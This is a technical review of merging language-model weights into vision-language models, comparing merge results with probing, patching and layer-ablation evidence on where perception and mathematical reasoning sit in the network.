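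A singular direction need not correspond to a single ability. Suppose training makes two changes of strength 1 to a matrix, one for each of two abilities, and their directions are 45 degrees apart on both the input and the output side. Singular value decomposition returns only directions at right angles, so it cannot return these two. Its strongest direction lies halfway between them and has a singular value of 1.71, while the other has a singular value of 0.29. Scaling the strongest direction would then affect both abilities equally.

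A better merge is also only indirect evidence for the map behind it, because a merge can be good for reasons unrelated to where abilities lie. It may add a better total amount of the donor, have more coefficients to adjust, or change the form of the answers. A correct map can also bring no improvement. In the network with two weights, vision tuning changed only layer 1 and reasoning tuning changed only layer 2. A merge that follows this map takes layer 1 from the vision-tuned model and layer 2 from the reasoning-tuned one, and its output is 6. Adding both task vectors everywhere also gives 6, because each vector is zero in the layer its tuning left unchanged.

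A guided merge can improve on an even one only if the donor's changes do harm in some places. It therefore shows where those changes help or harm the receiving model, but a layer can be a bad place to add donor weights for many reasons besides its role in perception. A more demanding test would check a separate prediction for each ability. If the total amount of the donor is held fixed, concentrating it in late layers should improve derivations without harming diagram reading, and concentrating it in early layers should harm diagram reading without improving derivations. None of these studies reports that pair of merges.

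## What a failed merge shows

Adding a mathematics donor to a vision-language model sometimes improves nothing and sometimes ruins an ability the model had. Each merge tests one donor, one method and one set of coefficients together. Any of these could have caused the failure, so neither result shows that perception and reasoning can't be combined.

### Idefics2 and Qwen2-VL

Chen and colleagues merged five donors into Idefics2 and report that most did not improve it. The table gives the unmerged model's accuracy in per cent and the change in percentage points after merging each donor. DynaMath has 501 problems with ten variants each.

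| Test | Idefics2 | MetaMath | Dart-Prop | Dart-Uniform | MAmmoTH-1 | MAmmoTH-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, mathematics | 47.4 | +1.9 | −1.3 | −0.4 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| MathVista, general | 57.0 | +0.8 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| MathVerse, mean of five versions | 19.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| DynaMath | 21.8 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| MathVision | 17.1 | −5.3 | −2.3 | −2.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

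(For MAmmoTH-2, the paper prints an overall MathVerse score of 18.4, a loss of one point. The five versions in the same row average 20.2, so the printed figure is probably a slip.)

This looks like small gains on most tests and a loss on one, rather than a failure to transfer anything. All five donors raised accuracy on MathVerse and DynaMath and lowered it on MathVision. The largest loss, with MetaMath, is 16 questions if the group used the reduced set of 304. Two of Ji and colleagues' merged Qwen models gave different results on 56 questions in a set of that size, and at that rate a difference of 16 is about two standard errors. The MetaMath loss is also the largest of the 25 changes in the table. On MM-Math, another set of problems with pictures, MetaMath was the best of the five donors, raising accuracy from 4.0% to 4.7%, while the two Dart donors lowered it to about 2.7%.

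The list of model files pairs Idefics2 with one Llama 3 donor, Dart-Prop. This is more likely a typing error than a merge of unrelated models, because Dart-Prop's scores are very close to those of Dart-Uniform, which is listed as a Mistral model.

Merging Qwen2-VL with Qwen2-Math changed scores even less. MathVista fell from 61.2% to 60.2%, MathVerse rose from 31.8% to 31.9%, and MathVision rose by 0.6 points, or about two questions. The paper calls the gains on MathVerse, DynaMath and MathVision significant, but they are too small to support that claim.

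### Had the models already learned the mathematics?

Chen and colleagues think Idefics2 had little to gain from merging because its developers had already fine-tuned it on a large amount of text, including worked mathematics, so its task vector should overlap with those of the donors. They suggest much the same for Qwen2-VL, but they don't report measuring the overlap in either model.

The paper's own scores give some reason to doubt that Idefics2 had already learned what the donor models could add. If it had, it would probably have started higher on the text-dominant problems of MathVerse, but it scored 24.4% before merging, slightly below LLaVA's 25.9%. Merging raised LLaVA's score to 32.0% at best and Idefics2's only to 27.3%.

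Idefics2 probably did have room to improve, since a different donor also did better. Ji and colleagues trained Mistral on mathematics by reinforcement learning and merged it into Idefics2 with a coefficient of 0.05, which they chose using another model. The ordinary merge gained 0.8 points on MathVista and 1.0 on MathVerse. Keeping only the strongest component of each weight change raised those gains to 2.2 and 2.8 points, each about two standard errors, and added 2.4 points on DynaMath.

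The evidence is mixed for a weaker form of the explanation, that models with more mathematical training gain less. The same method improved LLaVA about twice as much on MathVista and MathVerse, which fits, but Qwen3-VL-8B, by far the strongest of the three at mathematics, gained the most. Hu and colleagues also raised VL-Rethinker-7B's MathVista score by 2.5 points, even though that model had already been trained with reinforcement learning for visual reasoning.

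A proper test would train two copies of one vision-language model, one on mathematical text and the other on an equal amount of different text, and then merge the same donor into both. If Chen and colleagues are right, the second copy should gain much more from the merge. A check that needs less compute would test the backbone on text-only mathematics before and after the merge. If the backbone already matches the donor before the merge, there is little to transfer. If the merge improves its mathematics in text but not with images, the skill transferred and the difficulty lies in applying it to images.

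### When one change swamps the other

When Hu and colleagues merged the same two Qwen models, simply adding the task vectors cut MathVista accuracy from 55.4% to 31.1% and MathVerse from 24.8% to 9.3%, while IP-Merging raised MathVista to 60.2%. Chen and colleagues' merged model also scored 60.2% on MathVista, a point below what they measured for Qwen2-VL before any merge. Part of IP-Merging's gain may therefore come from compensating for prompting or scoring that lowered the original model's accuracy in Hu and colleagues' tests.

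They explain the collapse by a difference in size. The spectral norm of a matrix, written ‖M‖, is its largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can lengthen any input. Let M be the mathematics donor's change to a weight matrix and V the change from visual training. If ‖V‖ is at most ε‖M‖, where ε is a number between 0 and 1, then

(1 − ε)‖M‖ ≤ ‖M + V‖ ≤ (1 + ε)‖M‖

If the norms are 10 and 0.5, ε is 0.05 and the norm of the sum lies between 9.5 and 10.5, close to the 10 it would be without any visual training. Hu and colleagues conclude that the larger change overshadows the smaller one.

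The inequality is correct, but it concerns only size and doesn't show that the smaller change stops working. Let M multiply the first entry of an input by 10 and erase the second, and let V erase the first and multiply the second by 0.5. Their sum has a norm of 10, the same as M alone, yet it still turns the input (0, 1) into (0, 0.5), the output learned in visual training. The changes can interfere when the same input activates both. The input (1, 1) produces (10, 0.5), and if a later normalisation step divides this vector by its length, the visual part shrinks to about 0.05.

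If size is the problem, reducing only the donor's coefficient should restore visual ability. Hu and colleagues tried nine coefficients for simple addition, from 0.1 to 0.9, but they appear to have multiplied both task vectors by the same number. That would keep the ratio between the vectors fixed, and low values would also remove most of the visual training. Chen and colleagues gave visual training at least 0.8 of the weight in the merges whose coefficients they describe. If they did the same for Qwen2-VL, which merging barely harmed, the collapse has more to do with the coefficients than with any incompatibility between the two models.

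### Distance, settings and missing combinations

A donor can also move too far from the shared ancestor. Hu and colleagues list the DeepSeek donor they merged into InternVL3-8B as trained from Qwen2.5-Math, which had already moved away from Qwen2.5. Merging that donor by simple addition lowered InternVL3's MathVista score from 66.1% to 32.0%.

Two models can differ by a large change in their weights and still lie in the same basin of good models. To check whether they do, one could mix the two backbones in steps and test each mixture on text-only questions, which both parents can answer. If accuracy collapses in the middle although both ends do well, the models lie in separate basins, and no mixing share is likely to help much.

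Ji and colleagues did something similar with pictures, replacing a growing share of Qwen3-VL-8B's attention and MLP weights with those of their text-only donor:

| Donor's share | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, ordinary merge | 75.0 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.4 | 70.0 | 61.0 |
| MathVista, strongest components only | 75.0 | 81.0 | 80.5 | 78.9 | 76.5 | 75.2 |

Accuracy declines gradually, with no sign of a gap between the models. At a share of 1, the ordinary merge has no visually trained attention or MLP weights left in its backbone, yet it still answers 61% of the questions correctly. The table also shows that a null result can easily come from the settings. Someone who tried only the ordinary merge at a share of 0.2 would have found a small loss and might have concluded that this donor could not improve the model.

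If the same two parents merge successfully with another setting, tested on questions that weren't used to choose it, that is evidence that the first setting was wrong. Destroyed abilities need this check as well. When Hu and colleagues merged LLaVA-1.5 with ToRA-Code by TIES, accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, fell from 47.5% to 1.1%. With EMR, a method that applies a separate mask for each task, it was 48.0%. Because the same donor did no such harm under EMR, the TIES result alone doesn't show that the donor overwrote the weights LLaVA uses to read text. Similarly, merging the robot models with one coefficient per layer ruined action, while merging them by direction largely preserved it.

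Finally, the ability may depend on an interaction that neither parent has learned, as with the activation oracles that could extract secret words only after joint training. In that case, no merging method or coefficient should work, but training one model on both kinds of data should. The merged model's errors would also help distinguish these causes. If errors in reading and derivation are independent, its accuracy on problems with diagrams should be about its accuracy at reading the diagrams multiplied by its accuracy when given the facts in text. A score far below that would suggest that the model has both skills but can't use them together. If both skills are badly damaged, distance or a poor choice of settings is a more likely cause.

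### Predicting which merges work

It would help to know before merging whether two models will merge well. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) treat this as a property of each individual model. They trained one LoRA adapter for each of several hundred factual questions that Llama-3.2-3B had answered wrongly, and kept the 639 adapters that corrected the answer. They then merged each adapter with random sets of 50 others. An adapter's mergeability is the share of these merges after which the model still answers that adapter's question correctly.

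The scores varied much more than chance would produce. Adapters survived better when the original model had given the right answer nearly as much probability as its first choice. The size of the weight change hardly mattered, with a rank correlation of about 0.1. But in a second experiment, with adapters for 81 language tasks, the weight changes in the least mergeable group were almost twice as large as in the others, which gives some support to the idea of swamping.

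In that second experiment, mergeability was also higher on tasks that the original model could already do. But the mergeability score there is accuracy after merging, so if the original model gets 80% on a task, a merge that erased the adapter completely would still score about 80%. Part of the relationship therefore comes from how mergeability is measured. The factual questions avoid this problem because the original model got all of them wrong. However, an adapter that only has to change the model slightly to succeed can also lose most of its strength and still work.

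Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, argue that a merge's success depends on both the pair of models and the merging method. They fine-tuned CLIP classifiers on 20 image tasks, merged all 190 pairs with five methods, and measured how much of the original classifiers' accuracy each merged model kept. They then fitted a weighted sum of 28 properties of each pair and used it to predict the results for tasks left out of the fitting. The average correlation between prediction and result ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the method and the size of the classifier. Correlations in this range account for between about a fifth and a half of the variation, so much of what makes a merge succeed remains unexplained.

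The best predictor was the distance between the two models' loss gradients, which show how each model's error would change if its weights moved. Pairs with similar gradients merged better under all five methods. Other useful properties depended on the method:

- For weight averaging, DARE and TSV (which reduces overlap between singular directions), they included the overlap between the models' strongest input directions and the similarity of their internal states.
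- For task arithmetic and TIES, they included the distance between the task vectors and the overlap between their weakest directions.

Some properties even predicted success under one method and failure under another. Overlap between the strongest input directions, however, predicted success under every method. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that vision and reasoning merge well because their task vectors are orthogonal. It fits better with IP-Merging's rule of merging where those directions agree.

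Zhou and colleagues describe Rahamim and colleagues' analysis as restricted to adapters and based mainly on one merging method. That understates its range, because Rahamim and colleagues also report similar trends with full fine-tuning and mostly similar ones with other merging methods. The results from the 190 pairs also don't rule out a single-model property. A model with a very large task vector is far from every possible partner, so a measure of the pair can reflect a property of just one model. Rahamim and colleagues merged each adapter with 50 partners at a time, which averages out most of any one partner's specific effect. Their direct test of partners used only adapters with a perfect score, which are the least likely to be sensitive to the choice of partner. The 190 pairs could help settle the question if one predicted each result from the two models' average success with other partners,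 then measured how much the identity of the pair adds.

Chen and colleagues' merges suggest that a donor's effect depends on the recipient model. The Dart donors were the best for LLaVA but among the worst for Idefics2, while MAmmoTH-1 did little for LLaVA but was the best for Idefics2. The comparison is rough because the donors for the two models share training data but not weights.

Both mergeability studies measure how well a merge preserves the parents' abilities, but a merge of vision and reasoning is supposed to give the recipient an ability it lacks. If Qwen2-VL already had all of Qwen2-Math's abilities, for example, they would survive the merge perfectly and Qwen2-VL would still gain nothing.

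### Which models can still be merged

Researchers still found suitable pairs of open-weight models to merge in 2026. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) paired Idefics3 and LLaVA-NeXT with a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Llama 3, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Qwen2.5-Math. The newest family in these studies is Qwen3-VL. *PlaM* paired the versions with 4 and 8 billion weights with Qwen3 models of the same size. A shared family name doesn't establish which release is the ancestor. *PlaM* lists Qwen3-8B as the partner of Qwen3-VL-8B, while Ji and colleagues started their donor from Qwen3-8B-Base.

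The supply of suitable models depends on developers continuing to build vision-language models from finished language models. A model trained on text and images together from the start may have no text-only ancestor to subtract. A text-only model of the same shape could not replace that ancestor if its training began from different random weights, because its internal units would be in a different order. One could fine-tune one copy of the multimodal model on images and another on written mathematics, then merge the two. But the perception learned in pre-training would be in their shared ancestor and not in either task vector, so the merge could not locate it.

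In 2026, several groups tried aligning unrelated models before merging them. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) takes models trained from different random weights and searches for an ordering of units that keeps one model's weights from interfering with the other's internal features. In *Transport and Merge*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) merge language models of different sizes. They run both models on the same texts and record how strongly each pair of units correlates. Optimal transport, a method for matching two sets with the least total mismatch, turns these correlations into a table of how much each donor unit should contribute to each recipient unit. They use this table to convert the donor's weights, then blend them into the recipient's most active units.

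Merging an 8-billion-weight Llama model into a 1-billion-weight Malaysian model raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points across five subject areas, before further training. Merging a Qwen donor into a financial model raised its average accuracy from 32% to 34%. It is unclear how much of these gains comes from the donor's knowledge. After further training, the Malaysian model's score on humanities questions rose from its original 42.3% to 48.8% with the 8-billion-weight donor and to 47.7% with a 1-billion-weight donor.

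In *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead train a separate network to convert adapters for Qwen into corrections to an adapter for Llama. Because that network learns from examples of the tasks, an improvement could come from the examples as well as from the donor.

Neither method has a published test on vision-language models, and both would make it harder to locate an ability. In Cui and colleagues' method, every layer of the recipient can receive a mixture of all the donor's layers. Even if such a merge improved reasoning about pictures, restoring one of the recipient's original layers would remove parts of many donor layers at once.

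## Tests on activations with the weights left alone

Every hybrid model combines weights that were not trained together. When a hybrid does badly, the exchanged layer may lack the ability being tested, or the layers around it may be unable to use its output. Experiments on activations, the vectors a model computes while processing an input, avoid this problem because they leave the trained weights unchanged. Their results partly support the merging results on mathematics in the later layers, but they fit poorly with the idea that perception finishes early in the network.

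### Probing and patching

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's internal state. To test whether layer 10 encodes the number of objects in a picture, an experimenter records the state at layer 10 for thousands of pictures and trains the probe to predict the count. High accuracy on new pictures shows that the state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. A powerful probe may also compute the count itself from cruder information in the state.

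Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an internal state. If copying a state from a run on a picture of three cats into a run on a picture of two moves the answer towards three, the later layers must be acting on something in that state. Mismatch between the copied state and the later layers is limited because all the layers were trained together and the same model produces that state at that place. Some can remain because the patched run combines states from two pictures in a way that no single picture would.

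Patching can also compare a tuned model with its ancestor, but it measures something different from weight exchange. In the two-weight network described earlier, vision tuning raises w1 from 1 to 2 and leaves w2 at 1. Copying layer 2's weight from the tuned model into the ancestor leaves the ancestor's output at 1, but copying layer 2's output raises it to 2 because that output reflects the change in layer 1. Patching either layer therefore reproduces the full effect of tuning, even though training changed only layer 1.

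Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, found this kind of difference in text-only models trained to follow instructions. They copied either the weights or the activations of single components into the ancestor, and measured how much this restored an internal state linked to following the instruction. Copying weights identified components in shallow layers. Copying activations identified attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module) in the middle layers, which gather and pass on what the shallow components supply. Merging and patching can therefore produce different maps that are both correct.

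### A count the model can read but rarely uses

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used both kinds of evidence on pictures that contradict expectations. Their test set, VLMBias, pairs a normal picture with an edited one, such as a two-legged ostrich with a three-legged one. When asked how many legs the ostrich has, models often answer "two" for both pictures.

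Reinforcement learning on such pairs raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers, from 11.6% to 65.2% on the questions analysed. The group first tested hybrids, replacing a growing run of the original model's final layers with the trained ones. Accuracy rose most when they replaced the final 14 to 20 layers and less when they replaced the final 3 to 5. Replacing only middle layers gave 24.3%. If this means that accuracy climbed as the run grew from 14 layers to 20, the layers added during the climb were 16 to 21 (counting from 0, as the group does), which are in the middle of the network. These layers seem to need the trained late layers as well, since replacing only middle layers gave much lower accuracy.

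The trained model also had to write a five-part answer, from naming the object to giving the count, so the hybrids' results may partly reflect the transfer of that format. Zhou and colleagues consider the localisation coarse because hybrids can combine mismatched layers, and they ran the remaining tests on models with unchanged weights.

They trained one probe per layer to read a count from 1 to 9 at the last position of the prompt, where the answer begins. The probes were trained on ordinary photographs for which the model had given the correct count. They then tested the probes on the edited pictures for which the model gave the usual count instead of the true one. In 49.8% of these cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model, a reliable probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above one half. The prediction then returned to the usual count in later layers.

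This criterion is lenient. One layer is enough to meet it, and three legs is only one more than two, so an occasional probe error would qualify. Running the same test on the unedited pictures would show how often probes detect a leg that isn't there.

In the next test, which used 197 pairs of pictures, the model had to answer with a single number. The 3B model was correct on 138 of the unedited pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. For each layer, the group measured how far the edit moved the probe's output towards the true count, and whether this predicted how far the edit moved the model's output. In layers 12 to 23, each extra standard deviation of movement in the probe's output went with only 0.12 logits of extra movement in the model's output (logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). In layers 24 to 35, the figure was 0.88. The strong relationship began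 at 71% of the network's depth in this model, 59% in the 7B version and 77% in a LLaVA model built on Mistral.

Part of that rise is unavoidable because the model computes its output directly from the final state, so a good probe of that state has to agree with the output. The weak relationship in the middle layers is more informative.

### The jump at layer 27

To test causation, Zhou and colleagues patched the 3B model. They copied the state at the last prompt position from the run on the edited picture into the run on the unedited picture, one point at a time, and measured how much the true count's logit changed relative to the usual count's.

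| Point at which the state is copied | Average change |
|---|---|
| Input to layer 27 | 0.067 |
| Layer 27, after attention | 0.227 |
| Output of layer 27 | 0.223 |
| Output of the final layer | 0.301 |

A copy at the final layer reproduces the edited picture's output exactly, so 0.301 is the whole effect of editing the picture. By this measure, 22% of the effect had reached the last position before layer 27, and the attention step in that layer added about half of the whole effect.

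The group credits attention and finds no contribution from the layer's MLP, but the test could not have shown one. An MLP works on one position at a time, so it must turn the copied state into the edited run's output for that position. Copying before or after the MLP therefore has to give the same result, and the reported difference of −0.003 is presumably rounding error. The experiment does show that much of the information arrives through attention in layer 27.

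The lack of an effect in early layers also does not rule out that perception happens there. Even if it all did, patching the last position in those layers would do little, because the image positions keep their states from the unedited run and later layers can copy the old count from them again.

Other patching studies show how much the choice of position matters. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) copied states at one position at a time (the first, the last image or the last text position), in the layer where the answer was most readable. This changed well under 5% of answers in all three architectures. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) patched whole sequences in nine models. Patching only the image positions kept 97% to 101% of the whole-sequence effect in the LLaVA family and 70% in Qwen2-VL, while patching only the text positions changed at most 2% of answers. So a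 failed patch at one position is weak evidence that a layer plays no part.

Layer 27's effect is also small. A change of 0.301 multiplies the odds of the true count against the usual one by about 1.35, and the model still gets 191 of the 197 edited pictures wrong. This weak signal arrives at layer 27, but the model might use another route for questions it answers well.

Even so, these results show that claims about early perception need to separate extracting visual facts from using them. A model may extract a fact from the image by the middle of the network and still fail to use it in the late layers. Merging studies measure only the final answer, so if a donor's late-layer weights lower accuracy on questions about pictures, they may have damaged the use of visual facts but not their extraction.

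The same paper gives another reason to be careful with accuracy. Zhou and colleagues blurred the pictures from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until outlines disappeared. On average, 32% of the 3B model's answers, 29% of the 7B model's and 48% of LLaVA's never changed. The three models scored 34% to 38% with no image, compared with 55% to 68% with clear pictures. But some of the unchanged answers are reasonable. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, about half the answers stayed the same at every level of blur, and 93% of those were correct, while overall accuracy fell to 57%. A model that answered "no" for every unreadable picture would produce much the same figures.

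### Different visual tasks at different depths

The skills grouped under "perception" don't all depend on the same layers. In *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2025) swapped image tokens between paired pictures, as Li and colleagues did, changing only what later positions read at a single layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, recognising an object was most sensitive to swaps in layers 0 to 10. Counting was most sensitive around layer 12, where the swap changed 87% of answers. The peak was at layer 18 for locating objects (100%) and layer 22 for reading text (93%).

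Shi and colleagues describe each function as confined to two or three layers, but the layers they report for counting vary. The introduction places counting in layers 14 to 16 instead of near layer 12, and a later experiment lists twelve layers where swaps affected it.

They also removed the image tokens from the last layers altogether and ran standard benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. SEED mainly tests recognition, and CV-Bench tests counting and spatial relations.

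| Layers without image tokens | MMMU | SEED | CV-Bench | TextVQA | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 77.6 | 80.8 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Last 4 | 50.8 | 77.5 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 82.7 |
| Last 8 | 50.6 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 15.3 | 20.5 |
| Last 12 | 50.2 | 74.5 | 69.1 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| Last 18 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 44.2 | 12.2 | 14.3 |

The model's ability to read text and charts collapsed once layers 20 to 23 lost access to the image, which agrees well with the peak at layer 22. Recognition barely changed at that point. Both experiments show at which layers other positions take information from the image, but not where the model first worked out the image's content. Even so, a merge that disturbs layers 20 to 23 could ruin chart reading, which is a loss of perception by any ordinary definition.

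The depths also vary between models. In the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing image tokens from the last 8 layers lowered TextVQA accuracy only from 47.2% to 44.8%, but removing them from the last 16 lowered it to 18.1%. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the attention heads that matter for classifying and locating objects are in early to middle layers in LLaVA, but in middle to late layers in InternVL. A map made by merging into LLaVA may therefore not apply to the newer models that researchers now merge.

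The route image information takes also depends on the question. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) patched three models and found that information about relations between objects passes from image positions to the question's text and then to the last position, while information for recognition does not pass through the text. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that image tokens can skip the first six layers with no loss, or a slight gain, on general benchmarks. If those layers do little to refine the image, damage from overwriting them may have another cause.

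### Layers that mathematics depends on

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested text-only models by setting all the weights of one layer to zero. Although this changes weights, it amounts to skipping the layer and adds no weights from another model. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each in four versions: the pre-trained model, an instruction-tuned one, one trained on a stronger model's answers and one trained by reinforcement learning.

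In Qwen, removing layer 23 of 28 did the most damage to GSM8K and MATH-500. In Llama, the most damaging layers to remove were 15 and 18 of 32. Removing a critical layer lowered accuracy by 60% to 80%, and the same layers were critical in all four versions. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, no layer stood out, and the largest drops in accuracy were between 10% and 30%.

This supports the part of Chen and colleagues' map that puts mathematics in middle and late layers, although the layers are late in Qwen and in the middle in Llama. It also shows how a map made by merging could miss those layers, since post-training can improve mathematics without changing which layers the model depends on most.

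It is less clear whether these layers carry reasoning. In one problem the paper prints, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes and has to read 120. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly found a rate of 0.4 pages per minute and divided 120 by 0.4, but gave the result as 2,400 minutes instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama correctly set up 20/8 but gave the result as 4 instead of 2.5. Both models planned the solution correctly and failed at arithmetic. A solution with many calculations also has more chances for error than a one-line factual answer. Multi-step problems without numbers would help separate reasoning from calculation.

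Combined with Shi and colleagues' results, the Qwen result also weakens the claim that early layers handle perception and late layers handle reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reads text mainly around layer 22, next to the layer that matters most for mathematics in the text-only model, which belongs to the same family and has the same number of layers.

### When later layers compensate

Removing a layer can understate its importance, because later layers may make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another attention layer had a larger effect. Late MLPs normally lower the score of the leading word, and they lowered it less when the layer promoting that word was disabled. For middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that directly contributes 10 units would appear to contribute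 3.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes that this is a repair. In a small circuit for identifying the right name in a sentence, it found that the opposing components already push against the main ones in the intact model, so removing a main component removes what they were opposing. Whether or not this is a repair, the measured fall understates the removed component's importance, so the flat profile for factual recall may reflect compensation rather than an even spread of importance. Restoring layers in a merged model could have the same problem, because when one layer loses the donor's weights, later layers that still have them may compensate for part of the loss.

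### Adding a direction for reasoning

*L2V-CoT* adds a reasoning vector from a text-only model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to the internal states of a vision-language model. To compute the vector, the method runs the text-only model on 400 mathematics and science questions, once with step-by-step answers and once with direct answers, and averages the difference between the model's internal states in the two cases. It then converts the vector to the number of dimensions the vision-language model uses. During every answer, it adds the vector to the state at a middle layer and rescales the result to the state's original magnitude.

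The table gives accuracy in per cent for LLaVA-NeXT 8B, including the paper's own run of Chen and colleagues' merge.

| Version | MathVista, mathematics | MathVista, general | MathVerse | MMStar, perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 25.3 | 46.7 | 20.9 | 52.8 |
| Merged | 28.8 | 45.3 | 21.9 | 51.3 |
| Vector added | 34.0 | 51.0 | 25.5 | 55.6 |

The merge again raised the mathematics score by 3.5 points and lowered the general score, which independently supports that pattern. Adding the vector raised both scores. Better reasoning therefore does not have to reduce perception, although the two methods probably used donors of different strength.

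A vector that is the same for every question is unlikely to contain the knowledge needed to solve particular problems. It probably makes the model give longer, step-by-step answers instead, and the answers did get longer, most of all on reasoning questions. This adds to the suspicion that merges also work partly by changing how a model answers. However, a vector made in the same way from LLaVA's own states raised overall MathVista accuracy by only 1.1 points, compared with 6.6 for the donor's, so the source of the vector mattered.

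It is hard to say why the converted vector helps. The conversion treats the vector's entries as a signal and keeps only the slow variations from one entry to the next, but the order of the donor's internal units has no known relation to the order of LLaVA's. A random vector of the same length would be the natural control. Replacing the conversion with simple interpolation lowered the MathVista score to 31.1%, below the unmodified model's 35.2%, so at least not every vector helps.

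### Attention and perception during reinforcement learning

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B by reinforcement learning in four visual games and navigation tasks. In FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a grid with holes, the success rate rose from 16% to 78%. They also asked the model simple questions about single images, such as how many holes a map has. Accuracy on these questions rose by up to about 11 points, while supervised training on expert play did not improve it.

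During training, the count in the FrozenLake images became easier to read from the backbone's activations but not from the vision encoder's output. Probe accuracy rose from 81% to 92% at layer 17 of the backbone and from 81% to 86% at the final layer, while at the encoder's output it stayed between 66% and 69%. The pattern was the same for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where accuracy at layer 17 rose from 48% to 64%.

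The title's claim that the model did not learn to perceive is true only of the encoder. Extracting a count from the encoder's output is also perception, and the first half of the backbone got better at it. This differs from Li and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning did not improve vision in general, perhaps because these games reward a model for seeing the board correctly. The FrozenLake figures also show again a gap between what a probe can read from the activations and what the model uses. Before training, a probe could recover the count 81% of the time, but the model answered only 29% of the questions correctly.

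The group attributes part of the improvement to attention. Image tokens received 0.340 times the average attention per token before training and 0.358 times afterwards. To test whether such a shift matters, the group added a constant to the attention scores of image tokens in the untrained model. Adding it in the later half of the layers raised FrozenLake accuracy from 28.9% to 33.9%, while adding it in the earlier half raised accuracy to 31.7%. Sokoban accuracy rose from 25.0% to 27.9% with the later layers and 26.4% with the earlier ones. The percentages imply test sets of 180 and 140 questions, so the later layers' advantage is four questions in FrozenLake and two in Sokoban. More attention to the image seems to help, but there is little evidence that it helps more in later layers.

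FRANK's depth prior relies on image attention falling towards zero in deep layers. These results and the jump at layer 27 suggest that a small amount of image attention in those layers can still matter.

### Locating an ability and changing it

Research on editing facts uses causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", adding random noise to "Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to almost zero. The experimenter then restores the original states in a few layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns.

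Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, then edited MLP weights at different layers to make the model give a false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, while the tracing result explained 1.6%. Adding tracing to the choice of layer raised the figure to only 94.8%. Edits succeeded in almost every layer except the last one tested, which left little variation for tracing to explain, but tracing also predicted little with other editing methods and measures.

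*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) found that edits are more robust when they target the components that supply a fact instead of those that put it into words, so the method of localisation matters. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested 24 randomly chosen attention heads, searching for the edit at each one that would make a model most truthful. Five of them worked as well as the heads chosen by localisation, so a successful edit at a location does not show that the ability is there.

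Training experiments are just as mixed. Shi and colleagues trained adapters for spatial questions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, either in the layers they had linked to counting or in an equal number of weights elsewhere. Average accuracy rose from 82.1% to 85.0% with adapters in the counting layers, 82.7% with adapters elsewhere, and 84.4% with adapters in every layer. Most guided merges lack this kind of control, but the counting layers were also mostly in the middle of the network, where training may work better anyway. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared local and full training in five model families and found no rule for when localisation helps. Two candidate rules, recorded before they were tested on new families, both failed.

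*Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) shows most clearly that a component can carry a gain without being the best place to create it. Copying the activations of only five components from a fine-tuned Pythia model into its base model recovered more than 90% of the gain in the likelihood of correct answers on two of three tests. But when adapters of equal size were put in different places, their performance depended on more than location.

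### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

The table sets the main claims from merging against tests that import no weights from another model.

| Claim | Merging | Activations and disabled layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics depends on middle and late layers | Chen and colleagues' restored layers; the middle layers exchanged between languages | Nepal and colleagues: layer 23 of 28 in Qwen, 15 and 18 of 32 in Llama | Supported by both, at depths that vary by model |
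| The same layer can affect reasoning and perception differently | Restoring Llama's weights in LLaVA's early layers | *L2V-CoT*: early additions help reasoning but can harm perception | Supported by both |
| Gains in reasoning come with longer answers | LLaVA merged with Dart | *L2V-CoT* | Supported by both |
| Merging spreads reasoning over nearly all layers | Chen and colleagues' disabled modules | No direct test; other kinds of post-training left the critical layers unchanged | Merging only |
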